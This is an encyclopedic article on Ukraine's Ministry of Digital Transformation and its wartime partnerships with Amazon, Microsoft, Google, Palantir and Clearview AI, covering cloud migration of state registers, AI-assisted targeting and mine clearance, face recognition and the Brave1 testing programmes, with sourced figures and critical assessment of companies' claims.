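# Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation and its wartime AI partnerships with Western technology firms

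## How the ministry recruited foreign firms and moved state data to their clouds

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, or Mintsyfra (Мінцифра), is responsible for putting public services online. After Russia's full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, it also began to recruit foreign technology companies for the war effort. Amazon, Microsoft and Google stored state data in their data centres and helped to defend Ukrainian networks. Palantir, an American data-analytics company, supplied software that helps commanders choose targets, and Clearview AI, also American, supplied facial recognition. Much of this help was free. In later years Ukraine could offer companies in exchange the chance to test products in a real war and train military AI on combat data.

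### The ministry and its ministers

Oleksiy Honcharuk's government created the ministry on 29 August 2019 and put Mykhailo Fedorov, a 28-year-old former digital-marketing entrepreneur, in charge. His main project was the "state in a smartphone", a plan to offer every government service online by 2024. The ministry launched its app and web portal, Diia, in February 2020, and by October 2025 about 23 million Ukrainians used it. Diia works only if the state registers behind it do, so the ministry had a stake in the safety of state databases well before the invasion.

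Fedorov ran the ministry for more than six years under changing titles. In March 2023 parliament widened his remit to include innovation, education and science, and in July 2025 he also became first deputy prime minister. On 14 January 2026 parliament made him defence minister. President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him on 15 July 2026, during a government reshuffle. His work in those six months was for the Defence Ministry, even on projects that had begun at Mintsyfra.

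After Fedorov left, his long-serving deputy Oleksandr Bornyakov led Mintsyfra only as acting minister, although some lists give him as minister from January to July 2026. According to *Кінець епохи Мінцифри?*, an analysis on the Ukrainian business news site Економічна правда, people in the ministry expected parliament to confirm him once there were enough votes. A campaign of criticism against him, and later against Fedorov, prevented his confirmation. On 16 July 2026 parliament appointed Oksana Ferchuk instead. She had worked in telecoms and logistics before joining the Defence Ministry as an adviser in 2022, and had spent the past year there as deputy minister for digital transformation, the last six months under Fedorov.

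Ferchuk is the first head of Mintsyfra from outside Fedorov's original team. Three weeks into the job, she had kept his deputies and his strategy, according to *Знала Арахамію ще до війни*, an Економічна правда interview with her. But she could not inherit his political weight or his direct access to Zelensky, to which Економічна правда attributes much of the ministry's influence.

### From public appeals to investment

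The ministry had little to bargain with in the first weeks of the war, so Fedorov's team used Twitter to lobby and shame the world's largest technology companies into blocking their services in Russia. *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab* (Bergengruen, 2024) describes officials accepting whatever anyone offered, including cloud and cyber services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, Starlink satellite terminals from Elon Musk, Clearview's software, and experimental drones, cameras and jamming kits. "In the beginning there was no process. There was chaos," Bornyakov told Bergengruen. Fedorov also rallied an "IT Army" of 400,000 volunteer hackers.

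Ukraine rewarded its early corporate helpers with a Peace Prize established by Zelensky. Fedorov's ministry presented it to Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business in the summer of 2022, and Google also received one. The ministry described the prize as an award for firms that had left the Russian market. That description suited Microsoft, which had suspended new sales in Russia in early March, better than Amazon's cloud business, which said it had never invested there.

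By that summer Bornyakov and his colleagues had decided that they could not keep collecting donations and needed a long-term plan. "We decided, let's send a message that it's not about donations," Bornyakov said. They chose to build a technology sector that would help win the war and then support the economy afterwards, with Israel as the model. Ukraine had about 300,000 technology workers, many of whom had worked for American companies before the invasion. Donated equipment does little to keep these workers employed, but foreign investment and research offices might.

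He and Fedorov first tried the new message in July 2022 at the Ukraine Recovery Conference in Lugano, Switzerland, a meeting of governments and companies on rebuilding the country. Silicon Valley investors responded by launching the Blue and Yellow Heritage Fund for Ukrainian start-ups. John Frankel, a founding partner, said it was "not a charity" and he expected a high return. The ministry then widened tax breaks for defence-technology companies and sent what it called trade missions to conferences in Europe, North America and the Gulf. By the start of 2023, so many start-ups were offering ideas that the two men launched Brave1, an online platform to collect and sort defence proposals.

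Some firms had needed no persuading. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, travelled to Kyiv to meet Zelensky in June 2022, a month before Lugano.

The ministry used the new pitch alongside the old one. Bornyakov aimed the new pitch at investors and at companies that might open an office in Kyiv, while the large cloud providers continued to give their services away. The ministry signed memoranda of understanding with those providers. These are statements of intended cooperation, usually without binding prices, quantities or penalties. The sales effort has continued after Fedorov's tenure. In September, Euronews' *Kyiv's digital minister* (2026) reported that the ministry was inviting Europe to use Ukraine as an "AI sandbox", a place to try out new systems.

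### Amazon and the three Snowballs

Cloud migration means moving data and services from an organisation's own servers to data centres run by a provider. Ukraine had required certain government data and some private-sector data to be kept on servers inside the country, according to Amazon, whose cloud business is Amazon Web Services (AWS). This kept records under national control in peacetime, but in an invasion it would leave them all within range of Russian missiles. A week before Russian troops crossed the border, parliament passed a law allowing government and private data to move to the cloud.

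On 24 February, the day of the invasion, Liam Maxwell, head of government transformation at AWS, had lunch with Ambassador Vadym Prystaiko at the Ukrainian embassy in London. Maxwell had worked with Ukraine for years, and AWS was already helping Ukrainian organisations with their cyber defences. The Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* says the two men handwrote a list of the records the state most needed to protect. The list included the population register, land and property ownership, tax payments, bank records, education registries and anti-corruption databases.

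AWS moved the data using Snowballs, rugged storage units about the size of a suitcase. Someone connects one to a local server, copies encrypted data onto it and takes it somewhere the data can be uploaded to the cloud, which avoids slow or broken internet connections. Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022) reports that AWS sent three of them from Dublin. They reached Kraków, Poland, by the morning of Saturday, 26 February. Ukrainian officials then took them across the border by land, and Amazon says they arrived at their destinations late that night and early on Sunday. AWS engineers and their Ukrainian counterparts then began copying data.

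The Los Angeles Times reports that much of the information then went to the cloud over secure networks and that the loaded Snowballs went back to Amazon. But when the technology news site The Stack asked Maxwell whether anyone had taken the devices back out of Ukraine, he declined to answer on security grounds.

Simple arithmetic helps here. A Snowball of this type holds up to 80 terabytes, so three of them hold

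3 × 80 = 240 terabytes.

Amazon puts the total that it helped to move at more than 10 petabytes, or 10,000 terabytes, by the fourth month of the war. The three devices, filled once, could have carried

240 ÷ 10,000 = 2.4%

of that. To carry all of it, the same three would have needed about 42 full loads. The Snowballs were therefore a fast start for the most precious registers, which are small by the standards of modern storage. Unless AWS brought in many more devices or ran a constant shuttle across the border, most of the remaining 97% or so must have travelled over network connections, as the Los Angeles Times account suggests.

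PrivatBank, a commercial bank that serves 40% of the population, moved 270 applications and 4 petabytes of client data from 3,500 servers to the cloud in under 45 days. Moving 4 petabytes in 45 days requires an average of a little more than 8 gigabits per second, which is a heavy load, but good data-centre links can carry it.

Amazon's total of 10 petabytes includes data from 42 government authorities, 24 universities, a large remote-learning school and dozens of private companies, so it should not be taken as the size of the Ukrainian state's archive. The Los Angeles Times counts PrivatBank among the participants. If the total includes all of PrivatBank's data, the bank accounts for up to two-fifths of it.

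On 29 November 2022, Fedorov and Maxwell signed a memorandum of understanding at re:Invent, the AWS conference in Las Vegas, to continue the cooperation in 2023. (The Stack dates the signing to 30 November, but Amazon and the caption to a photograph of the event both give the 29th.) Fedorov told the audience that AWS's decision had "saved the Ukrainian government and economy". He was thanking a donor at its own event, so he was not a neutral judge, and nobody can know what would have happened without the backup. His claim does have some support, because Microsoft has reported that a Russian cruise missile struck a Ukrainian government data centre, the kind of loss the copies guarded against.

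The memorandum covered more than emergency backup. Fedorov said it would expand the use of cloud technology in government agencies and businesses, and that thousands of Ukrainians would train on AWS products. Amazon also stood to gain. Free courses enlarge the pool of people who know its systems, and Maxwell told the Los Angeles Times that other countries, especially in East Asia, had asked about backing up government data abroad.

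The Los Angeles Times puts Amazon's whole Ukraine effort, including the data transfer, at about $75 million by December 2022. According to Amazon's timeline, that figure also covers medical supplies, blankets, food, toys and books for refugees, and devices for schoolchildren. The share spent on cloud work is unstated, so the cost of the migration itself is unclear.

### Microsoft's free years

Microsoft donated the most cloud services of any company for which figures exist. Early in the war, its president, Brad Smith, said it had already provided more than $100 million in technology and services "without asking to be paid a penny", according to ITPro's *Microsoft says it's provided over $100 million in tech support*. The company moved Ukrainian systems into data centres across Europe, and its security analysts tracked Russian attacks on Ukrainian networks. Smith said the first attack hit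 300 targets at once, including government bodies, banks, IT companies and farm businesses.

Microsoft has provided its free cloud services one term at a time, with a separate announcement for each. *Microsoft надасть технологічну допомогу Україні на 100 мільйонів доларів*, a November 2022 press release from the ministry (Мінцифра), records the first term, which ran to the end of that year, and the extension to the end of 2023. Microsoft described the same extension in *Extending our vital technology support for Ukraine*. Ostiller's *Minister* and Omelchenko's *Microsoft to extend free access to cloud services for Ukrainian government agencies* both report that Fedorov announced the extension for 2024. Volokita's (2025) *Microsoft to continue supporting Ukraine in 2025 by providing free cloud services* covers the following year, and Microsoft (2026) announced the current term.

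| Free service until | Announced | Value given for the new term | Total since February 2022 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | During 2022 | None | None | Мінцифра |
| End of 2023 | November 2022 | About $100 million | More than $400 million, new term included | Microsoft |
| End of 2024 | November 2023 | $100 million (figure published in 2025) | $540 million | Ostiller, Volokita |
| End of 2025 | January 2025 | $100 million | None | Volokita |
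| End of 2027 | June 2026 | None | More than $700 million | Microsoft |

In January 2025 the ministry's press service said that Microsoft had provided "more than US$500+ million in 2023", then $100 million in 2024 and the same again for 2025. The 2023 figure is widely repeated, but read literally it cannot be right. Microsoft's total of just over $400 million in November 2022 already included $100 million for 2023, which leaves about $300 million for 2022. Adding the ministry's figures for 2023 to 2025 brings the total to $1 billion, yet in June 2026 Microsoft claimed only "more than $700 million".

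The figures are consistent if the $500 million is a running total. In November 2023 Fedorov said that Microsoft had provided $540 million "so far". Another two and a half years at $100 million a year would bring that to $790 million by June 2026, which still fits Microsoft's wording. The press service almost certainly mistook the total since the invasion for a single year's donation.

All of these figures are valuations of donations, which Fedorov describes as a mix of free services, technical support, equipment and grants. A company has little reason to put a low value on its own donation, so the totals are a better guide to the scale and continuity of the help than to what Ukraine would have paid on the open market.

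The term announced in January 2025 ended that December, and Microsoft made its next public promise on 26 June 2026, at the Ukraine Recovery Conference in Gdańsk, where it extended free cloud services for government institutions, schools, universities and regional authorities to the end of 2027. The service seems to have continued in between. Microsoft wrote of "continuing to offer" it, and УНН's *Microsoft продлит технологическую поддержку Украины еще на год* (2026), a Ukrainian news agency report, described the extension as one for another year, which implies that 2026 was already covered. While acting minister, Bornyakov also signed a new memorandum with Microsoft on cloud services, digital skills and AI, according to Ukrinform's *From AI to cloud technologies*.

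Public bodies need legal permission to use even free cloud services, and that permission is temporary. They have been using cloud services during a transitional period under Cabinet Resolution 154, which the Cabinet extended in December 2025 to 31 December 2026. The American Chamber of Commerce in Ukraine, a business association, welcomed the extension in *Cabinet of Ministers Extended Transitional Period for Public Procurement of Cloud Services*. It explains that many state systems rely on global providers with international security certificates, and that national requirements do not yet fully match those standards. The chamber wants the law on cloud services to close the gap. Mintsyfra has drafted a cloud strategy for 2026 to 2031, *Концепція розвитку хмарних послуг в Україні на період 2026–2031 років*, which is based on the constant threat of strikes on data centres, cyberattacks and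 power shortages.

### Google and the Diia.AI assistant

Google's role is the closest to AI, and its monetary value is the least documented. Bergengruen lists the company with Microsoft and Amazon among those that protected Ukraine from cyberattacks and moved critical government data to the cloud. The ministry's fullest account, *Ukrainian cyber resilience in focus* (2026), dates from February, when Google presented Ukraine as a case study at the Munich Security Conference. In it, officials confirm that they moved government services from local servers to Google's cloud. One benefit they name is automatic checking of every device and entry point that tries to connect. They don't give the arrangement's value or terms, and the ministry and Google both had an interest in presenting it as a success.

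The same account describes two AI projects built on Google models. Diia.AI, an assistant that handles requests for public services, runs on Gemini, Google's commercial model. The ministry says that Gemini processes these requests without storing users' data or training on it. The ministry is also building a Ukrainian national language model on Gemma, which Google releases for others to download and run themselves. Ukraine can therefore run a Gemma-based model on its own servers and keep the data there, whereas Diia.AI depends on a model that Google controls.

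The assistant has helped 3.7 million citizens, according to *Створюємо технологічне майбутнє під час війни* (Ферчук, 2026), the new minister's column on her first hundred days. This is the ministry's own count, and it doesn't show how many of those people got the help they wanted.

### What the hosting made possible

The migration let the Ukrainian state keep working after it lost buildings and servers. When Fedorov announced the 2024 extension, he said that Russian forces had destroyed archives and offices without causing a collapse, because the most important data was in the cloud. Hosting records such as a land register is distinct from military AI, such as systems that find targets or steer drones, and Diia.AI is a civilian service.

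Specific cases support him better than the general claim does. Kherson National Technical University moved more than 20 terabytes of student records, research and core systems to the cloud during the Russian occupation of the city, and kept teaching online after losing its campus. Refugees could prove their degrees to employers abroad because the education ministry's records had survived. AWS helped the State Land Cadastre build a system that lets owners look up their property remotely, and the copies preserve ownership records in case an occupier gives houses to other people. These examples come from Microsoft and Amazon, which naturally chose favorable ones, but they describe specific institutions and services.

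The cloud hosting was less purely civilian than the list of registers suggests. Ostiller reported in 2023 that Microsoft provided free storage to the military as well as to schools and hospitals. In June 2026 Fedorov, by then defence minister, thanked Microsoft for cloud infrastructure "supporting essential government and security operations", but did not say which operations he meant.

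## What Palantir's and Clearview AI's software does for Ukraine

Palantir and Clearview AI supplied software to analyze data, for example to work out where a Russian gun is firing from or identify a soldier in a photograph, while the cloud providers kept Ukraine's data safe and available.

### Karp's visit and the memorandum of 2023

Palantir's CEO, Alex Karp, crossed the Polish border on foot with five colleagues on 1 June 2022 and met Zelensky and Fedorov in the presidential bunker the next day. According to the official account from the President of Ukraine (2022), Karp offered to open an office in Ukraine and develop products with Ukrainian specialists. Fedorov ran a civilian ministry, but he spoke at the meeting about strengthening the army, so the partnership had a military purpose from the start.

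Mintsyfra's main contribution was to introduce Palantir to the rest of the state. The ministry and Palantir signed a memorandum of understanding in May 2023. In Palantir's announcement, deputy minister George Dubynskyi said the ministry had created "a successful point of entry" for the company. The memorandum focused on reconstruction, which meant cataloguing damage to buildings and infrastructure and using software to plan repairs. It also provided for projects with the armed forces. The announcement gave no prices.

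Bergengruen found that by early 2024 more than half a dozen Ukrainian agencies were using Palantir's products, including the ministries of defence, economy and education. Fewer than a dozen local employees did much of the company's work in Kyiv, often from co-working spaces. They adapted the software to Ukrainian needs and dealt directly with officials.

### From raw data to a proposed target

Palantir's battlefield analytics software in Ukraine combines images, sensor readings and reports to help commanders understand events and choose actions. The data come from drones, commercial satellites, people on the ground, radar that works through cloud, and thermal cameras that detect troop movements and artillery fire. Ukraine's allies add classified intelligence.

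The software then places all this on one map. For example, a satellite might photograph a vehicle at the edge of a wood, a thermal camera might detect heat at the same spot an hour later, and a villager might report hearing guns nearby. Three different organisations might hold these clues, which are weak individually but together suggest an artillery position. Bergengruen watched a Palantir engineer search, in a few clicks, data that would once have taken hundreds of people to analyse.

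Next, Palantir's software suggests what to do. David Ignatius's December 2022 Washington Post column, *How the algorithm tipped the balance in Ukraine*, described a demonstration in which two Ukrainian officers studied digital maps of the battlefield at Bakhmut, overlaid with targeting intelligence that came mostly from commercial satellites. The program also suggested which available weapons would best hit a given target, according to a summary of the column in Babel's *Why is there an IT specialist in every Ukrainian army brigade*. Palantir says its models learn from each strike.

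Military officials make the final decision and can pass an enemy position to commanders on the ground or order a strike themselves. In UNITED24 Media's May 2026 interview *Palantir's AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine*, Karp said that people must be able "up to the last moment to pull the plug". Human oversight also remains critical in decisions to attack with partly autonomous drones, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

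That safeguard is limited because an officer who approves a strike chooses from options that the software has already narrowed down, and may have little time to check what it left out. Karp himself asked "who's responsible?" if an algorithm generates a military decision and it goes wrong, Reuters reported (Dastin, 2023).

### Palantir's four products

*General AI*, a survey of military AI in Ukraine by the independent Russian outlet The Insider, distinguishes four Palantir products, which press accounts often treat as a single program. *PayPal billionaire, secret service money and AI training grounds*, from dev.ua, adds detail on civilian uses.

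| Product | What it does | Evidence of use in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| MetaConstellation | Combines data from different satellites and quickly obtains images of a chosen area | Officials trained on it (Bergengruen); the military uses it for reconnaissance and targeting (The Insider) |
| Gotham | Finds links between events, objects and people for armies and intelligence agencies | Fedorov has not confirmed it (The Insider) |
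| Foundry | Connects separate data systems, mainly for civilian users | Economy and education ministries (The Insider); regional planning (dev.ua) |
| AIP | Adds language models, so that a user can ask a question and receive several courses of action with a forecast | The Insider describes the product but names no Ukrainian user |

Ukraine may well use Palantir's Gotham, but its use of MetaConstellation and Foundry is much better documented. A demonstration video on Palantir's website briefly shows a battlefield in Ukraine, but The Insider could not tell whether the footage reflects real Ukrainian use or is only a visualisation. Fedorov has said that Palantir's systems help to plan long-range strikes, which is the kind of work Gotham was built for, but he did not name the product.

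### Clearing mines with Foundry

Ukraine has become the most heavily mined country in the world. Unexploded munitions endanger more than 6 million civilians and keep farmers off large areas of land. The Economy Ministry has to decide where clearance teams should go first.

Palantir's Foundry helps officials decide where to clear mines. Yulia Svyrydenko, then economy minister, showed Bergengruen how the software combines dozens of data streams that officials had previously kept separate. Models then use humanitarian, economic and geographic factors to estimate where clearance would do the most good.

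A made-up example shows what the ranking involves. Two sites would each take a team 20 days to clear. Site A is farmland that would earn $20,000 a year. Site B would earn only $5,000, but it lies across the path that 800 villagers use to reach a clinic. Site A comes first on income alone. Site B overtakes it if the ministry values a year of safe passage at more than

($20,000 − $5,000) ÷ 800 = $18.75 per villager.

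Software can rank thousands of sites and update the ranking as new surveys arrive. But officials still have to decide how much weight to give safe passage, and changing that weight can reverse the order.

The ministry used this work to plan how to bring 80% of contaminated land back into economic use within ten years. Reaching that target would take far more than good software, including trained teams, machines and money. According to *$400 billion US tech giant helping Ukraine is now facing backlash* (Mukhina, 2026), Svyrydenko and Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for the UK and Europe, signed an agreement between the ministry and Palantir in London on 3 March 2024.

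The Education Ministry uses Palantir's software to keep schools open. The software maps which schools face air-raid alerts or power cuts, the condition of nearby roads, and how long students would need to reach a shelter with wi-fi. Officials can use these maps to decide where to send laptops or how to run national exams with less disruption.

Prosecutors must connect a vast amount of evidence to particular crimes. Andriy Kostin, then prosecutor general, told Bergengruen that his office used Palantir's software to link allegations to satellite images, troop movements, and photographs and videos that Ukrainians had posted online. Investigators can use these links to decide where to look, but they still have to show that a video is genuine and that a particular unit or person was responsible.

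The reconstruction work in the 2023 memorandum has also continued. According to dev.ua, the ministry responsible for communities and territories uses Foundry for regional resilience plans. The ministry uses the software to map damage by combining satellite data with state registers, test different plans for rebuilding an area, and look for weak points in power, heating and other basic services.

### Air attacks and strikes inside Russia

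Karp returned to Kyiv on 12 May 2026. By then Fedorov was defence minister, so the military projects he announced belonged to the Defence Ministry. He named three areas of joint work, which Meduza's *Palantir CEO visits Kyiv* (2026) also lists:

- a system for analysing Russian air attacks in detail;
- AI for processing large volumes of intelligence data;
- the use of Palantir's technology in planning strikes deep inside Russia.

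The first project's progress at that point is less clear. LB.ua's *Ukraine and Palantir develop AI-powered system for detailed analysis* reports that the partners had already created the air-attack system, but Censor.NET's *Ukraine and Palantir Technologies are implementing AI in war, Fedorov says* reports that it "is being created". Both reports draw on Fedorov's announcement, so neither independently confirms the other. Detailed records of past attacks could help air defenders see which routes Russian drones use most and where they get through.

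Through this work, the Defence Ministry wants to identify every aerial target and intercept at least 95% of them, Chomsky reports in *Ukraine and Palantir discuss AI cooperation to strengthen air defence*. A separate project, Brave1 Dataroom, lets approved developers train detection models on combat data using Palantir's infrastructure.

Several outlets have also linked Palantir to PRISMA, a program that Ukraine's military intelligence agency uses to plan long-range drone flights. PRISMA compares the results of earlier flights with what Ukraine knows about Russian air defences, and suggests other routes. Khomenko, citing a CNN report from 31 May 2026, writes in *Inside Ukraine's Palantir-Powered AI War Room Guiding Drone Strikes Deep Into Russia* that Palantir developed the program. dev.ua writes only that Palantir helped launch it. According to The Insider, the name PRISMA appears on screens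 in the background of the CNN film, but nobody says it. Fedorov's remark about strike planning is consistent with Palantir having a role in PRISMA, but it does not establish who built the program.

### Delta, Ukraine's own system

Delta is the battlefield management system that Ukrainian units use to share a live map and connect drones, sensors and commanders. Development began in 2016, six years before Karp's visit, and a Defence Ministry innovation centre continues the work. Soldiers can open it on a phone or tablet.

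The Insider describes four of Delta's main parts. Delta Monitor shows the positions of Ukrainian and Russian forces. Vezha collects drone video and analyses it with AI. Target Hub distributes targets among neighbouring units, so a crew that spots a vehicle but has no suitable drone left can pass the target to a unit that has one. Mission Control records what drone crews are doing, including their launch sites, routes and tasks.

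Delta, which Ukraine built itself, helps units in the field share a view of the battlefield and coordinate their actions. Palantir's known military work in Ukraine focuses more on analysis and planning, such as combining satellite images with intelligence or preparing a long-range strike. The two overlap, because Delta's Vezha module also uses AI to find objects in video and Palantir's software also produces maps. Defense News describes Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military uses, as the American equivalent of Delta.

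Dan Driscoll, then US Army secretary, told the Senate in May 2026 that Delta was "absolutely incredible". He was also arguing for reform at home, as he contrasted Delta with American systems that he called "compartmentalized". Ukraine has since moved further into planning with its own Marichka system. *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack* (Amir, 2026) presents Marichka as a challenge to the part of the war stack that Palantir still holds.

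### How much did the software matter?

On 1 February 2023 Karp said that Palantir was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". A spokesperson added that the software helped Ukraine to target equipment such as tanks and artillery. Dastin's report contains no figures to support Karp's claim. The claim is also vague, because "targeting" could mean finding a tank, confirming its position or choosing the weapon, and a program might help with most of one task and little of the others.

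UADN's *From Kyiv, to Kharkiv, to Kherson* quotes Fedorov as saying that the system was "especially useful during the liberation of Kherson, Izium, Kharkiv and Kyiv regions". The claim is doubtful for Kyiv region, because Russian troops had left it by early April 2022, two months before Karp met Zelensky, and Bergengruen dates Palantir's work with the Ukrainian government to that summer.

He may have been thinking of help from Ukraine's allies. The blog post *The market for battlefield intelligence* (2022) quotes a passage from Ignatius's column that describes NATO partners running the same Palantir platform on a vast scale from a command post outside Ukraine. Karp's claim could also be more plausible if he was counting targets that allies found and passed on. But the blogger thought the column read "partly like an ad from Palantir", and the company had staged the demonstration in Kyiv with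 Karp's approval.

Bill LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, took the opposite view. "The tech bros aren't helping us too much in Ukraine," he told a conference in November 2022, as Breaking Defense's *LaPlante pokes Silicon Valley tech bros, calls for increased munitions production* (2022) shows. Later accounts often treat the remark as an answer to Karp, who had not yet made his claim. Bergengruen's article of February 2024 dates the remark only to "in November", which reads as November 2023.

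LaPlante argued that mass production of serious weapons mattered more than AI or quantum computing. Breaking Defense quotes no measurements of the software's effect, and as the official responsible for buying weapons, he had his own reasons to stress production. But Ukraine's ammunition shortage made his point reasonable.

The two claims are compatible, because Palantir could have helped with most targeting while making a modest difference to the course of the war. An army that can fire 1,000 shells a day gains little from a list of 5,000 good targets if it can already find 1,000. Better software can still help the army choose the most valuable targets and waste fewer shells, but it can't supply more shells.

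An independent test of the software would compare similar units with and without it, measuring how quickly they struck after finding a target and how often they hit. This would require strike records, which armies have good reasons to keep secret. Outside research, such as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) study of private technology in the war, examines how much armies have come to depend on companies rather than how well the software works.

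Results on the battlefield don't isolate the software's effect either. The Insider reports that Ukraine raised its interception rate for Shahed attack drones from 83% to 91% during Fedorov's six months as defence minister. Russia launched about 27,000 of these drones over the winter, by the Defence Ministry's count, and for that number the improvement would mean

27,000 × (0.91 − 0.83) = 2,160

fewer drones getting through. That is a large gain. But Ukraine was also deploying more interceptor drones and changing how its air defences worked, so the figure can't show how much of the improvement came from Palantir.

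Karp later made a smaller claim. In the May 2026 interview, he said of Ukraine's targeting system, "Parts of that system are us, but a large part was built by them." He was speaking to a Ukrainian state-run outlet and had reason to flatter his hosts. He and Fedorov have since announced a new defence company together, so neither is a neutral judge of the other's work. The later statement is still the more credible of the two because it fits much better with what is known about Delta.

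### What Ukraine paid

As of February 2024, Ukraine had not paid Palantir for its tools and services. The company covered part of the cost itself, and Bergengruen reported that partner countries had contributed tens of millions of dollars to offset its investment, according to Palantir's recent earnings data.

The later terms are less clear. dev.ua reported in 2026 that the Education Ministry still uses the tools free of charge under a separate memorandum. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* noted in November 2026 that, for the military work, public releases about Brave1 Dataroom specify neither the commercial terms nor the rights to the data. The 2024 arrangement may no longer cover everything.

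Working in Ukraine also gave Palantir, long criticized for its work with US immigration enforcement, a popular cause and a chance to show its products in a major war. "People often have preconceived notions about Palantir, but our products work," its vice-president Josh Harris told Bergengruen.

### Clearview's face recognition

Clearview AI collects photographs of people from public websites and social media. When an official uploads a picture of a face, the software turns the face into a set of numbers, compares them with those of the faces in its collection and returns the closest matches. These may lead to a name or a social media profile. The official must then decide whether any match is right.

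By early 2024 some 1,500 officials in 18 Ukrainian agencies were using the tool. Ukrainian officials told Bergengruen that it had helped to identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers who took part in the invasion, which made it possible to link them to evidence of alleged war crimes. They have also used it to identify Ukrainian collaborators. Spread evenly, the total comes to

230,000 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 153 identifications per official,

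or about one and a half a week over two years. That is a believable workload. But the total comes without an error rate, and it doesn't show how many identifications anyone confirmed by other means or used in court.

False matches are a serious risk with a collection this large, because searching more faces turns up more strangers who look like the person in the picture. If the program wrongly matched only one face in a million, a search of a billion faces would produce about 1,000 false matches. War photographs are harder to match because they are often blurred or show injured people. If 1% of Ukraine's identifications were wrong, 2,300 people would have been misidentified. An error could lead investigators to the wrong soldier or place a Ukrainian civilian under suspicion of collaboration.

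Privacy groups object to the tool even when it identifies people correctly. Most people whose photos Clearview holds never consented, and the company has faced accusations of breaking European privacy law. Human-rights groups told Bergengruen that unchecked access could lead to mass surveillance. The number of agencies with access adds to that concern, because a tool adopted to identify invaders could remain in use for ordinary policing after the war. Ukraine also hopes to join the European Union, which would require it to apply European privacy law itself.

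Ukrainian officials defend Clearview by pointing to its value in the war. Leonid Tymchenko, a deputy interior minister, called it the country's "secret weapon" against Russian troops. Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, argued that people only really appreciate such technology in a crisis. Both arguments are about usefulness and leave open how accurate the software is and what limits should apply to it in peacetime. Clearview has benefited too. Ton-That said that Ukrainian engineers had "definitely made our product a lot better".

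## Ukraine as a testing ground and supplier of battlefield data

Clearview's software improved because Ukrainian engineers used it during the war. Fedorov built a national policy on this kind of exchange. Companies would bring their technology to Ukraine, soldiers would show them what worked, and Ukraine would gain weapons, investment and eventually its own industry.

### Fedorov's argument

"Our big mission is to make Ukraine the world's tech R&D lab," Fedorov told Bergengruen for her February 2024 article. He called the country "the best test ground for all the newest tech" because companies could try their products in real conditions. Tests at a firing range don't include an enemy who jams the radio link, hides vehicles under trees and changes tactics a week later, so a drone that flies well there can fail at the front. Its maker may not find out why without going to the front.

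The offer also had commercial appeal. Deborah Fairlamb, whose fund invests in Ukrainian start-ups, told Bergengruen that nobody at one European defence conference would look at a product without a "Tested in Ukraine" stamp. Her fund stood to benefit from that view, but larger companies were also committing money. The Turkish drone maker Baykar put nearly $100 million into a research and manufacturing centre in Ukraine. *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov* (Macaulay, 2025) reports that by October 2025 Germany's Helsing and America's Anduril were among the foreign firms developing products on the front lines.

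As demand grew, Ukraine became more selective. A senior Palantir executive told Bergengruen that the new message was "you're lucky to be here". By August 2025 Fedorov was also bargaining with Ukraine's battlefield data, which he has called one of the country's "cards" in negotiations with other countries, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*. In March 2026, with Fedorov now at the Defence Ministry, the Cabinet agreed to let partners train AI models on the data. Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko called this an "experimental project", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026).

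Battlefield data is one of the few advantages Ukraine can offer its partners. The Polish think tank OSW argues in *Build with Ukraine* (2026) that the main advantage of working with Ukraine is direct battlefield experience rather than a technological edge. Kyrylo Budanov, head of the Presidential Office, told business representatives in April 2026 that Ukrainian defence companies rely almost entirely on foreign components. Partners can make better chips and motors than Ukraine, but they can't replicate its footage from four years of drone warfare. Sharing the data also helps keep allies interested and paying in the fifth year of the war, a motive Reuters notes in *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026).

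### Brave1 and Test in Ukraine

Brave1 mainly serves Ukrainian developers, helping them find funding and soldiers to test their products. By early 2024 it had received more than 1,145 submissions, and Fedorov's office said hundreds were in battlefield tests. By September 2026 it had financed Ukrainian projects worth 6.2 billion hryvnias, well over $100 million, and awarded more than 1,000 grants, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Brave1 вже профінансував українські defense-розробки на 6,2 млрд грн*. The average grant was therefore at most 6.2 million hryvnias, which might pay for a prototype but not a production line.

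Foreign companies have had their own route since July 2025, when Brave1 presented Test in Ukraine at a military conference in Wiesbaden, Germany. The German arms maker Diehl had already completed the first trial, of a ground robot, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*. Fedorov, still digital minister, promised that participants would "instantly receive feedback from the military", as Scroll.media's *Test in Ukraine* quotes him. Kohanets, in *Ukraine Emerges as Global Battlefield Lab for Next-Generation Drone Warfare*, sets out how it works:

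1. The company applies and obtains a permit.
2. It tests the product at a proving ground under near-combat conditions, or lets Ukrainian specialists run the trial.
3. Brave1 connects the company with soldiers, who recommend changes from their experience at the front.
4. Some companies also receive battlefield data, and some products go on to tests in combat.

Foreign companies that test their weapons in Ukraine get a better product and a selling point, while Ukraine gets an early look at the weapons and sometimes a new supplier for its own manufacturers. Occam Industries, a British start-up that writes AI software for drones, brought European-made systems that did well in early tests but were poorly suited to the front. Brave1 paired the company with Ukrainian manufacturers, and Occam's software now runs on Ukrainian drones bound for combat.

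About 45 foreign companies had applied to test weapons in Ukraine by 12 August 2025, according to DefenseMirror's *Some 45 Foreign Firms Apply To Test Weapons in Ukraine* (2025). Brave1's chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, told Business Insider that hundreds had applied by May 2026 and dozens were running tests, according to Kohanets's summary of its reporting. Applications show only that companies are interested. Oleksii Vyskub, the first deputy defence minister, said that Ukrainian makers often update a drone every three months, and he could name just one Western company ready to work at that speed. He urged the others to keep full-time staff in Ukraine.

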